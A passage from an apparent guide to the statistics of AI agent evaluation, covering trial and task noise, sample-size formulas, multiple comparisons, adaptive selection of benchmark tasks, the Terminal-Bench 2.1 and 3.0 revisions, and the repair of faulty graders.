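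These findings come mostly from questions and short programming problems rather than agent tasks. The public SWE-bench results contained only one attempt per task, so Wang could measure the total noise but couldn't separate prediction noise from data noise. The balance between the two also depends on settings such as temperature. On CRUXEval, another programming benchmark, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

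The agent benchmark *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 84 game-development tasks in Roblox Studio, with 16 attempts at each task. Even with that many attempts, the smallest difference a paired comparison could be expected to detect was 9.2 points for the median pair of models, and between 6.2 and 11.7 points across all pairs. An unpaired comparison would have needed a difference of 18.3 points.

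A detectable difference of 9.2 points implies a standard error of about 3.3. With 16 attempts per task, variation between trials could account for at most about a third of the variance behind that error. The rest comes from real differences in which tasks the models can do. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash had average scores only 0.1 points apart but differed significantly on 17 individual tasks, with Claude better on some and Gemini on others. Making this suite much better at ranking models on similar work would therefore require more tasks rather than more attempts.

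### More tasks or more trials?

If the total number of trials is fixed and adding tasks takes no extra resources, running one trial on each of many tasks is always at least as good as running several trials on fewer tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues show this by writing the variance of a score as σ_b²/*N* + σ_w²/*B*, where *B* is the total number of trials, *Nm*. When *B* is fixed, only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides the trials among tasks. In their example, the between-task variance is five times the within-task variance, so running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

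New tasks do cost something, though, because each needs a clear criterion, a tested grader and an audit. Let *c* be the cost of preparing one task, expressed as a number of trials. For a paired comparison, the lowest variance for a given budget comes from this number of trials per task for each agent:

*m* = √(*c* × σ_w²/ω²)

If a new task costs as much as 20 trials, and the variances are the 0.09 and 0.04 used above, *m* is about 7. If the tasks already exist, the evaluator should run each one once before repeating any. If the agents are so alike that their gap barely varies from task to task, repeated trials are nearly as useful as new tasks, as in Wang's comparison of two training runs.

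Repeated trials can help a small suite detect effects, but they don't make it adequate. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) used 17 tasks with three trials each to test whether written guidance in a software project improves an agent's work. In simulations, this design detected a true 30-point effect only 57 percent of the time. For a 15-point effect, increasing the trials per task from three to ten raised the chance of detection from 13 to 58 percent. These figures don't fit the paper's claim that repeated trials barely help, but its conclusion that the study needed more tasks is sound, since detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

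### Calculating the size

To plan a comparison, the evaluator has to choose the probability of declaring a difference between equal agents, usually 5 percent, and the probability of detecting a real difference of a chosen size Δ, usually 80 percent. The second probability is called the power.

The first choice means that the measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors before the evaluator declares one. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measurement would fall short half the time. To exceed the threshold 80 percent of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher:

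Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

Bjarnason and colleagues apply this to whole runs. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of σ and each agent completes *n* runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is σ√(2/*n*). Substituting this and solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 2 × (2.80 × σ/Δ)²

The median standard deviation in the SWE-bench Verified runs was 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, and 36 runs of the benchmark's 500 tasks is 18,000 trials per agent. The same 1-point difference would take 8 runs per agent to detect with the least variable configuration and 51 with the most variable.

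The formula treats σ as known, so the evaluator needs an estimate of it from earlier runs. According to the paper's table, one run per agent can be enough to detect a 5-point difference if σ is 0.7, but the evaluator can't estimate σ from a single run.

More importantly, the nine runs compare the agents only on these tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured σ by repeating the same 500 tasks, so it doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks. Suppose again that the agents' true gap has a standard deviation of 20 points from task to task. For similar tasks in general, the smallest difference that 36 runs could reliably detect would then be 2.7 points rather than 1, and even unlimited runs would only lower it to 2.5.

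For that second question, the evaluator needs the number of tasks as well as the number of trials. Combining the formula for paired variance with the requirement that Δ be 2.80 standard errors gives:

*N* = 2.80² × (ω² + 2σ_w²/*m*)/Δ²

The table shows how many tasks the invented case would require.

| True difference to detect | 1 trial per task | 5 trials | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 173 | 60 | 32 |
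| 5 points | 691 | 239 | 126 |
| 2 points | 4,317 | 1,492 | 785 |

Few agent suites have 691 tasks, so many can't detect a 5-point difference from single runs. It is also easy to overestimate what an experiment can detect. An early draft of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) estimated that its main experiment could detect differences of 4 to 5 points, which the final version corrects to about 8 to 10. The plan had 864 trials in each condition, but they came from only 144 tasks, and the paper estimates that they were equivalent to 400 to 550 independent trials.

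### Where the simple formulas fail

The formulas assume that the average difference follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few tasks. Suppose each agent attempts 100 tasks once. B alone solves 18, A alone solves 8, and the agents get the same result on the other 74. B leads by 10 points with a standard error of 5, and the bell curve gives a *p*-value of 0.046, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. An exact test computes the chance that 26 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8, which is 7.6 percent. The exact test is somewhat cautious, but a finding that depends on the choice between two reasonable tests is weak.

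The bell-curve approximation is worst for scores near 0 or 100 percent. An agent that passes 50 tasks out of 50 has an estimated standard error of zero, yet its true failure rate could be almost 6 percent. Wang cites Bowyer and colleagues (2025), who advise against using the approximation for fewer than a few hundred questions, but adds that with 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails. Keller and colleagues propose fitting a statistical model that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. This often gives narrower intervals, but only if the statistical model's extra assumptions about the data are correct.

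Related tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. If ten tasks use the same software project, for example, an agent that misunderstands the project may fail all ten. When tasks come in groups of *g* and results within a group have correlation *r*, the variance is 1 + (*g* − 1)*r* times what the simple formula gives. For 100 tasks in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 2.8. The standard error rises from 4.9 points to 8.2, about the same as for 36 unrelated tasks.

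The evaluator can check for correlation within groups of tasks by treating each group as a single unit and recalculating the standard error. Turkel and colleagues did so because their 84 tasks take place in only 11 game worlds. They found almost no correlation within a world, and the standard errors rose by an average of only 6 percent. That result may not hold for other suites, where tasks in a group may have more in common.

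Repeated trials of one task are the most closely related of all, and treating them as independent makes an estimate for similar tasks look far too precise. With 100 tasks and five trials each, the invented agent has 500 results, for which the formula for independent trials gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The correct figure is 4.1 points for tasks like these and 1.3 for these tasks alone. The paper by Mustahsan and colleagues includes the independent-trials formula for confidence intervals, although it conflicts with the variance formula later in the paper.

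In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran each of 15 tasks five times and calculated intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping each task's five results together. Intervals based on individual attempts would have been misleadingly narrow, typically by a factor of about 1.5. They did not rank their four highest-scoring Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 agents, which scored from 93.3 to 98.7 percent, because a paired test could not distinguish any two of them.

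Trials can also depend on each other if an agent remembers earlier ones. *CogArena* (2026) gives agents psychology experiments with many trials per session. The agent keeps a record of its own actions and tends to start repeating them, so 40 responses may amount to far fewer independent choices.

The last problem arises when an evaluator tries many variants and reports the best. Suppose ten equally good versions of an agent each attempt the same 100 tasks once. If each version's score has a standard error of 3 points from trial variation, the highest of the ten scores will average about 4.6 points above the true rate. If 20 useless changes each have a 5 percent chance of appearing to help, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one appears to help is 64 percent.

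One remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. The Holm method sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With 78 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/78, the next below 0.05/77, and so on until one is not below its threshold. Among the 78 pairs of models in OpenGameEval, 34 differed significantly when Turkel and colleagues tested each pair separately, and 15 still did after this correction.

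Another remedy is to run the winning variant again and report only the new result. New trials on the same tasks exclude any luck that may have helped the variant win the first run. To find out whether the variant merely suits those tasks, the evaluator needs to test it on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

Checking the results repeatedly while the trials are running makes a false positive more likely. An evaluator who tests for significance after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will find a false difference about 14 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

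### Can an evaluator stop early?

Full runs are expensive, so evaluators may want to run part of a suite and stop once one agent is clearly ahead. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) tested this by replaying finished results from four benchmarks, with the tasks in many random orders, and applying a stopping rule to each pair of agents.

The rule drew repeated random samples from the tasks seen so far and declared a result only if at least 95 percent of the samples agreed. It also required tasks from every group in the benchmark, such as every software project in SWE-bench, roughly in proportion to the group's size. If either condition failed, it left the comparison unresolved. Huang considered a share of the tasks sufficient if the rule contradicted the full benchmark at most 5 percent of the time in either direction, almost always covered the groups,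 and left at most a quarter of comparisons unresolved.

| Benchmark | Pairs of agents | Tasks per pair (median) | Share needed to find which agent scores higher | Share needed to find whether the lead exceeds 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 153 | 585 | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench | 6 | 278 | 25% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78 | 496 | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 276 | 300 | More than 95% | 35% |

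The share therefore varies too much for a general rule such as "a quarter of the tasks is enough". On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks rarely led to a wrong conclusion, but only because 94 percent of comparisons remained unresolved. Reporting only the error rate would make a quarter of the tasks look sufficient.

Part of the requirement came from the rule about groups rather than uncertainty about the agents. When Huang allowed one task fewer per group, 75 percent of SWE-bench Lite was enough to find which agent scored higher. But ignoring the groups can be worse. On τ-bench, running the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost only 11.5 percent as much as running them all, but it never covered the required mix of customer-service domains and missed four of the five cases in which one agent led another by more than 5 points.

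The study counted a result from fewer tasks as correct if it matched the full benchmark's result, which could itself be due to luck. For the 18 agents on AppWorld's leaderboard, 15 percent of the tasks, or about 88 of 585, usually gave the same answer as the full set. Two new agents with similar scores might need more than 88 tasks, and the full result might not hold on new tasks.

### A procedure for deciding

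1. **State the question and the smallest difference that matters.** The evaluator decides whether the claim is about these tasks or tasks like these, and how large a lead would justify switching agents. If the new agent costs more, a 1-point lead may not be worth detecting.
2. **Estimate the noise.** Five pilot runs of each agent give the within-task variance. To estimate ω², the evaluator takes the variance of the average differences between the agents on each task and subtracts the part due to trial variation, 2σ_w²/*m*. Wang found that without this kind of correction, the estimate could be off by 70 percent even with 2,000 questions. If pilot runs are too expensive, Wang's rule gives a rough standard error for a single run.
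3. **Calculate the number of tasks and trials.** If the total is unaffordable, the evaluator can look for a larger difference or limit the claim to the existing tasks. Running the comparison anyway will probably produce an unclear result.
4. **Write the plan down.** It should name the agents, tasks, number of trials, statistical test and stopping rule, so that nobody can choose them to suit the results.
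5. **Run both agents under the same conditions.** A paired comparison can't remove the effect of a difference in setup, such as the resource settings that moved Anthropic's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points.
6. **Calculate the difference and its 95 percent interval.** The evaluator averages the trials for each task first, then the differences between agents, and treats related tasks as one group. Several comparisons need a correction such as Holm's, and errors by a language model judge make the interval wider.
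7. **Compare the interval with the smallest difference that matters.** If that is 5 points, the possible results look like this:

| Interval for B's lead over A | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 6 to 14 points | B is better by enough to matter |
| 1 to 9 points | B is better, but perhaps not by enough |
| −3 to 4 points | Any difference is too small to matter |
| −2 to 9 points | The evaluation cannot tell |

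People often mistake an inconclusive result for evidence of equality. A test that finds no significant difference is evidence of equality only if it could have detected one. For example, one test in *CogArena* checks for a human-like preference in moral choices. It would need about 50 trials to detect the preference reliably, but the benchmark allows only six, so an agent that shows no sign of the preference may well have it.

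In the invented case, 100 tasks with five trials each give a standard error of 2.8 points. If B leads by 4 points, the interval runs from −1.4 to 9.4, so the result doesn't show which agent is better. No result from this evaluation could have shown that the agents were within 5 points of each other, because the interval extends 5.4 points either way. The evaluator would need 239 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 5-point difference. Adding tasks until the lead becomes significant would raise the risk of a false finding, so it is safer to treat the first result as a pilot and analyse a new set of tasks separately. If the evaluator can't afford that, they should report the interval, say that the success rates don't show which agent is better, and choose on price or speed.

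## Choosing tasks that separate better agents from worse ones

Few evaluators can run 239 tasks five times each, but choosing better tasks can make the same number of trials more informative. If every agent passes a task every time, running it doesn't help show which agent is better.

### Measuring signal and noise

Developers often train small language models to decide how to train a large one. They might train a small model on each of several collections of text, then use the collection that led to the best score. This works only if the benchmark ranks the small models in the same order as the large ones. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied which benchmarks do so, using these definitions:

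signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score of the models

noise = standard deviation of one model's last *n* checkpoints / their average score

signal-to-noise ratio = signal / noise

Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during training. The last few hardly differ in ability, so most of the variation in their scores is due to chance.

The researchers compared 25 collections of training text in pairs. For each benchmark, they counted how often small models, with 60 to 750 million parameters, ranked a pair in the same order as models with a billion parameters. Neither the spread of scores (the signal) nor the noise predicted this agreement well alone, but the ratio of signal to noise explained 63 percent of its variation. On HellaSwag, for example, scores had little noise but were also very close together.

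Three changes raised the ratio:

- **Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark.** Using only the 16 best subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, raised agreement by 2.6 points.
- **Averaging over checkpoints.** This raised agreement on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9 to 71.3 percent.
- **Replacing pass/fail scores with a continuous measure.** The researchers scored each model by the probability it gave to the correct answer. On the programming benchmark MBPP, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8.

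Agreement on 16 MMLU subjects doesn't show that those subjects can stand in for the whole test. Heineman and colleagues also suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has only 57 subjects, so about seven would be in both groups by chance.

### What carries over to agents

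The ratio works for agents if the noise is measured across repeated runs instead of checkpoints. Averaging over trials then replaces averaging over checkpoints. The continuous measure has no direct equivalent for agents, but partial credit is the closest.

The measured signal also depends on which agents the evaluator includes. Adding one very weak agent widens the range of scores without making it easier to separate the best two. To compare two particular agents, the evaluator should divide the gap between their scores by the standard error of that gap.

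Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied a related ratio to more than 30,000 trials from 22 agent benchmarks. They divide the variance of the signal by the variance of the noise, and convert the result to a reliability between 0 and 1:

reliability = ratio / (1 + ratio)

Whether a score difference is signal or noise depends on the claim. If a model works especially well in one harness, that advantage is real for someone choosing a complete agent but noise for someone ranking the models themselves. The benchmarks ranked complete agents with a reliability of at least 0.94. For ranking models, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, which corresponds to signal-to-noise ratios from about 0.2 to 5.

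Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10, because each model had run in so few harnesses. For ranking models across many kinds of work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are statistical projections, not results of new trials. They suggest that evaluators who want to rank models should try a second harness before writing more tasks of the same kind.

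### What saturated tasks do to the ratio

Suppose a suite has 100 tasks, and agents A and B both always solve 60 of them. On the other 40, B's success rate is 10 percentage points higher than A's. Over the whole suite the gap is only 4 points, because the agents score the same on the 60 saturated tasks.

The other 60 tasks add no noise either. If each agent's results on the 40 tasks have an average trial variance of 0.2, the gap on those tasks has a standard error of √(2 × 0.2/40), or 10 points, with one trial per task. Over all 100 tasks, the standard error is 4 points. The gap and its standard error both shrink to 40 percent of their values on the 40 tasks, so the ratio between them stays the same.

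| Suite | Trials per agent | Gap | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 discriminating tasks and 60 saturated ones | 100 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| The 40 discriminating tasks alone | 40 | 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 discriminating tasks | 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

Deleting the saturated tasks therefore saves 60 percent of the trials but doesn't make the comparison more precise. To make it more precise, the evaluator could replace them with tasks like the other 40. The evaluator could also use the saved trials to repeat the 40 tasks, which gives the same 6.3 points if the claim is only about those tasks.

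Nearly saturated tasks are worse than saturated ones for comparing agents because they add more noise. If both agents passed the 60 easy tasks 95 percent of the time, the gap would still be 4 points, but its standard error would rise to 4.7. Deleting those tasks would increase the ratio of the gap to its standard error.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates how much each task reveals about ability. The Rasch model, useful for finding broken tasks, describes a task only by its difficulty *z*. The two-parameter model adds the task's discrimination *a*, which measures how sharply it separates agents:

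P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−*a*(θ − *z*))

Here θ is again the agent's ability. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time, and a larger *a* makes the chance of passing rise faster with ability around that point. The next table shows five tasks attempted by agent A, whose ability is 0, and agent B, whose ability is 0.5.

| Task | *z* | *a* | A passes | B passes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
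| Medium difficulty, high discrimination | 0.25 | 2 | 38% | 62% | 24.5 |
| Medium difficulty, ordinary discrimination | 0.25 | 1 | 44% | 56% | 12.4 |
| Medium difficulty, low discrimination | 0.25 | 0.2 | 49% | 51% | 2.5 |
| Very hard | 3 | 1 | 5% | 8% | 2.8 |
| Very easy | −3 | 1 | 95% | 97% | 1.8 |

A trial's Fisher information measures how much we can learn from it about an agent's ability. It equals *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of passing and *a* is how steeply that chance rises with ability. For a given *a*, it is highest when *p* is one half. One trial at 50 percent then provides about as much information as three at 90 percent or 25 at 99 percent.

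A pass-or-fail result is also noisiest when the pass rate *p* is 50 percent, but the gap between agents grows faster than the noise as *p* approaches that point. This holds only if ability determines the result. The ambiguous refund task, for example, has a medium pass rate but a discrimination near zero.

Results from real agents fit this pattern. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. The three strongest models had their largest advantage on tasks of medium difficulty and only a small advantage on the easiest and hardest ones.

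To estimate the parameters, the evaluator needs results from many agents on the same tasks. Software then finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most likely. After a new agent runs a few tasks, the model can estimate its ability and use that to predict its results on the remaining tasks. *Enough is enough*, a LessWrong post, explains that the information from several tasks can be added together only if their results are independent among agents of the same ability.

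### How much accuracy smaller suites lose

Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, used the two-parameter model to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. Before predicting an agent's score, they removed from the data every agent built on the same model family. On SWE-bench Verified, guessing the average score of the remaining agents was off by about 14 points. With the agent's results on one well-chosen task, the average error was 8 points, and after 20 tasks it was 3.4.

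The adaptive procedure chose tasks well because it re-estimated the agent's ability after each result and then picked the task that would be most informative at that level. Johnson and Helm also compared summaries of the agents' transcripts, which helped most when an agent had run only a few tasks.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) used 574 runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. It fitted models to the earlier 287 runs and tested them on the later 287. Adaptively selecting 200 of the 519 questions gave an average error of 1.0 points, compared with 1.8 for a random sample.

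The developers still chose a simpler method for daily use. They sorted the questions by difficulty, divided them into groups, and kept one question from each group. With 200 questions, the error was 1.4 points. Every run used the same questions, so the developers could see which results had changed.

Other studies ran about a tenth of a benchmark's tasks. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reduced four versions of SWE-bench to 10 percent of their tasks, and *cua-speedrun* reduced OSWorld to 32 tasks.

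| Study | Tasks run | Average error, best method | Average error, random tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Helm, SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 3.4 points | 8.2 |
| Johnson and Helm, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 20 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| She and Lin | 200 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Duan and colleagues | 10% | 4.1 | – |
| *cua-speedrun* | 32 | 4.4 | 5.1 (balanced by difficulty) |

An error of 4 points is acceptable for roughly placing a new agent, but not for comparing two agents that are 4 points apart. Item response theory can also do worse than random selection. In *cua-speedrun*, a one-parameter method fitted to only eight agents had an error of 8.1 points. Duan and colleagues warn that choosing tasks only by how much information they provide tends to select very hard, similar tasks, so they also balanced their selection by difficulty.

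A much simpler rule, which needs no fitted model, is to keep only tasks that earlier agents passed 30 to 70 percent of the time. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, applied this rule to seven agent benchmarks and removed 44 to 70 percent of the tasks. Agent rankings on the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.94 with rankings on all tasks, where 1 means the same order. Random subsets of the same size averaged 0.88.

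Most of that advantage came from a few benchmarks. On CORE-Bench Hard the filter reached a correlation of 0.90 and random subsets averaged 0.78, but on Terminal-Bench 2.0 both averaged 0.98. An eighth benchmark, SciCode, had only four tasks of medium difficulty out of 65, too few for the filter to work. Keeping the hardest tasks was the worst strategy, with an average correlation of 0.64 over the eight benchmarks.

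When Ndzomga tested agents in a harness that had not been used to select the smaller set of tasks, the predicted scores became much less accurate, but the agents' order stayed nearly the same. Even when the rank correlation is high, a ranking can contain the errors that matter most. In that test, even the best selection methods put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order, and close pairs are the easiest to reverse. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* measures reliability separately for each size of performance gap, and finds that very small subsets often rank language models no more consistently than random ones.

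All these studies, like Huang's replay of finished results, treat the full benchmark as the ground truth, so they can show how much accuracy a smaller suite loses but not whether it separates agents better than the full one.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0

Terminal-Bench 3.0 instead replaced the suite with 74 harder tasks. According to its announcement, scores on the older version had bunched together as tasks became saturated. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both running in Claude Code, were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 and 12.7 points apart on version 3.0.

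A larger gap between agents' scores is an improvement only if the noise didn't grow as much, and the announcement gives no margins of error. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists 83.8 ± 2.3 percent for Fable 5 and 78.9 ± 2.6 percent for Opus 4.8. The gap is 1.4 times its own standard error if those margins are standard errors, or 2.8 times if they are 95 percent margins.

For version 3.0, the announcement plots 265 trials by Fable 5 and 369 by Opus 4.8, so variation between trials gives the gap a standard error of at most about 3.6 points. The gap of 12.7 points is at least 3.5 times its standard error, so that ratio improved for this pair, though perhaps by much less than the gap did.

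The pair in the announcement was a favourable choice. The next table lists the six agents with scores on both versions, ordered by their version 3.0 scores, and gives each agent's lead over the one below it.

| Agents | Lead on 2.1 | Lead on 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 over Opus 4.8 | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| Opus 4.8 over GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra over Grok 4.5 | −0.9 | 3.0 |
| Grok 4.5 over Sonnet 5 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
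| Sonnet 5 over GPT-5.6 Luna | −1.1 | 0.3 |

The range from best to worst roughly doubled, from 9.2 to 19.5 points, with most of the extra separation between Fable 5 and the other five. Heineman and colleagues calculate signal by dividing the range by the average score. Their measure rose eightfold, from 0.12 to 0.96, but mostly because the average fell from 78 to 20 percent. The noise is divided by the same average, so the lower average raises it too, and a relative signal means little until the evaluator has calculated the ratio of signal to noise.

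Version 3.0 also covers more kinds of tasks, including some outside programming, so Fable 5 may have gained because it is better at the new kinds.

### Capability suites and regression suites

Saturated tasks can't separate agents that solve them all, but they can still show that a change has broken something. Anthropic recommends two kinds of suite. A capability suite tests what an agent can't yet do reliably, so its pass rate should start low. A regression suite tests whether the agent can still do what it used to do, so its pass rate should stay near 100 percent. When agents pass a capability task almost every time, the task moves to the regression suite.

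For a regression suite, the evaluator should look at individual tasks rather than the average. A change that breaks one task completely lowers the average by only about one percentage point, which is easy to miss. A single failure isn't a reason for alarm, though, because an agent that passes each of 100 tasks 99 percent of the time will pass all of them in only 37 percent of runs. If the evaluator reruns a failed task three times, a broken task will fail every time, while a sound one has about a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

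Some ways of saving money would hide the changes an evaluation is meant to detect. She and Lin tested a method that reuses old results for questions whose outcome rarely changes. If an update causes a failure on a question that used to pass, the method will keep counting it as a pass until someone reruns the question.

### When the selected tasks favour some agents

Suppose two equally good agents, A and B, each reliably solve half the tasks in a suite, and which tasks A solves is unrelated to which tasks B solves. If the evaluator keeps only the tasks that A fails, A will score 0 percent and B will score about 50 percent. Repeating the trials won't reveal this bias, because A will fail those tasks again.

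A weaker form of this may have affected Harbor-Index, the suite that Shi and colleagues built. They started with tasks that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed in at most a third of trials. After several audits, 82 tasks remained. The final test included newer Claude and GPT models but the same Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose failures had helped select the tasks. Gemini scored 13.4 percent in its own harness, compared with 28.0 for GPT-5.5 and 20.7 for Claude Opus 4.8. Some of that gap may come from the way the tasks were selected.

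Choosing hard tasks has other risks. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates for Harbor-Index as broken. The suite also barely separates weaker agents, since the six lowest-scoring models passed between 2 and 8 of the 82 tasks. But it should take longer to saturate than a suite of medium-difficulty tasks. Comparing today's agents requires tasks they pass about half the time, while tracking progress for years requires many that they fail.

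Tasks of medium difficulty become easy as agents improve. Under the two-parameter model with *a* = 1, if today's agents pass a task half the time, agents whose ability is higher by 3 will pass it 95 percent of the time. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tested 11 ways of predicting scores from subsets of 19 language model benchmarks. All of them relied on new models being similar to the old ones, and their accuracy fell markedly when the new models were stronger.

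### Testing the selection

An evaluator can only tell whether a selection works for other agents by testing it on agents that weren't used to choose the tasks. Leaving out one agent at a time is a weak test if closely related agents remain, so Johnson and Helm removed whole model families. She and Lin applied their fixed subset to 299 runs from five other kinds of agent. With 200 questions, the average error rose only from 1.40 to 1.47 points.

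Testing a task selection on agents released after those used to make it comes closest to real use. Ndzomga selected tasks using the agents already on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, ranked the next agent to arrive, and repeated this over three and a half months. The correlation with the full ranking was 0.975. But the selection became less reliable as agents improved, and Ndzomga warns that a sudden jump in ability can make it obsolete. An evaluator can simulate such a jump by selecting tasks based on the results of the weaker half of the agents and testing the selection on the stronger half.

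A subset's ranking of agents will partly agree with the full suite's simply because the subset is part of the suite. The evaluator should therefore also compare the subset's ranking with the ranking on a random sample of the tasks left out. If agent B leads by 10 points on the selected tasks but has no lead on a large sample of the others, the selection probably favours tasks that B specialises in. Before concluding this, the evaluator should check that the other tasks aren't all saturated, since no agent could lead on those.

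Even a selection that passes both tests can measure something less relevant. Suppose the 100 tasks in the worked case are a fair sample of what customers ask for. Switching from A to B would then help 4 more customers in every 100, because the 10-point gap applies only to the 40 percent of requests that are hard. An evaluator who replaced the easy requests with more hard ones would compare the agents more precisely on unusual refunds, but could no longer tell from the score how many customers each agent would serve well.

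An evaluator can report both a hard-task score and an overall score by running the hard tasks often and the easy ones occasionally, then weighting each group by its share of real requests. Suppose 40 percent of real requests are hard, and agents A and B both succeed on all the easy ones. If B succeeds on 70 percent of the hard requests, its overall score is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 100, or 88 percent. If A succeeds on 60 percent of them, it scores 84 percent. The occasional runs of the easy tasks also show whether the agents still succeed on all of them.

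## Repairing an evaluation and comparing scores across versions

Replacing easy tasks or repairing faulty ones changes a suite, so the evaluator has to work out which old scores can still be compared with new ones. If agent A scored 60 percent last month and agent B scores 64 percent on the repaired suite, the 4-point difference may come from the agents, the repair or chance.

### From a reported fault to a repaired task

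One error in the refund grader still needs repairing. The grader fails a trial if the card company declines the first refund attempt, even if the second succeeds.

Before anyone edits the task, the evaluator should record the fault, noting the trial, the task's version, the outcome and why the verdict is wrong. The evaluator then looks for the cause. Here the instruction and the environment are sound, but the grader treats the record of the declined attempt as an unauthorised change.

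The evaluator then decides whether to repair the task or remove it. Repair makes sense if people can agree on what counts as success and the repaired task will still test the intended ability. A task whose solution is on the web fails the second condition, because changing the grader cannot remove the solution from a model's training data.

The evaluator could stop the false rejection by making the grader ignore declined attempts, which move no money, or by deleting the check that nothing else has changed. Before accepting either repair, the evaluator runs the new grader on the saved outcomes. In the table, the evaluator has already corrected the grader's other error, which let an agent edit the delivery address.

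| Outcome | Correct verdict | Old grader | Ignore declined attempts | Delete the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| First attempt declined, second succeeds | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The agent does nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Right refund, plus a new delivery address | Fail | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |

Both repairs raise the score of an agent that often encounters declined cards, so a higher score can't show which repair is right. Only the last row distinguishes them. Deleting the check loosens the grader enough to pass this agent, but the grader would then also pass an agent that refunded the customer's other order.

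When a grader enforces a requirement that the instruction doesn't state, the instruction should state it if it matters to the user, and otherwise the grader should drop it. Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, published its own repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which it fixed this mismatch on 11 tasks by stating in the instruction what the tests checked. Buchanan and colleagues, who led the official repair, more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating what the grader expects can give away part of the answer.

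Z.ai also added a note to five tasks telling the agent that it could not view images directly. The note helps a text-only model but misleads one that accepts images. The official repair made no changes for particular harnesses, so every agent attempts the same task.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0: faults in 28 of 89 tasks

Before Terminal-Bench 2.0 was released in November 2025, people and language models carefully reviewed its tasks, and testers tried to pass them by cheating. Within months of the release, users had filed more than 50 reports of faults.

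In a November 2026 paper, Buchanan and colleagues describe the repair, which used three AI agents. The first collected evidence from each task's files, earlier trials and users' reports. The second identified the cause of any fault and drafted a repair. The third ran the reference solution and looked for mistakes in the second agent's conclusion. The agents could only propose changes, and a human maintainer decided whether to accept them.

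Terminal-Bench 2.1, released on 6 May 2026, repaired faults in 28 tasks. About half of these faults were newly discovered, and the rest had appeared in earlier audits and reports.

| Cause | Tasks | Share of the 28 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and grader disagree | 16 | 57% | The tests enforced unstated requirements or rejected valid solutions |
| Drift | 12 | 43% | A software package, website or other outside dependency changed after release |
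| Environment | 8 | 29% | Limits on time, memory or processing power were too tight |

The counts add up to 36 because some tasks had more than one kind of fault. Eight tasks had drift as their only fault, so they may have worked correctly at release.

Two auditing agents, one built on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other on GPT-5.4, mostly agreed on what each task's main fault was, or that it had none (Cohen's kappa of 0.80). Cheaper models agreed reasonably well on which tasks to flag but poorly on which had drifted (0.21 to 0.41), so Buchanan and colleagues relied on rerunning the reference solutions to detect drift.

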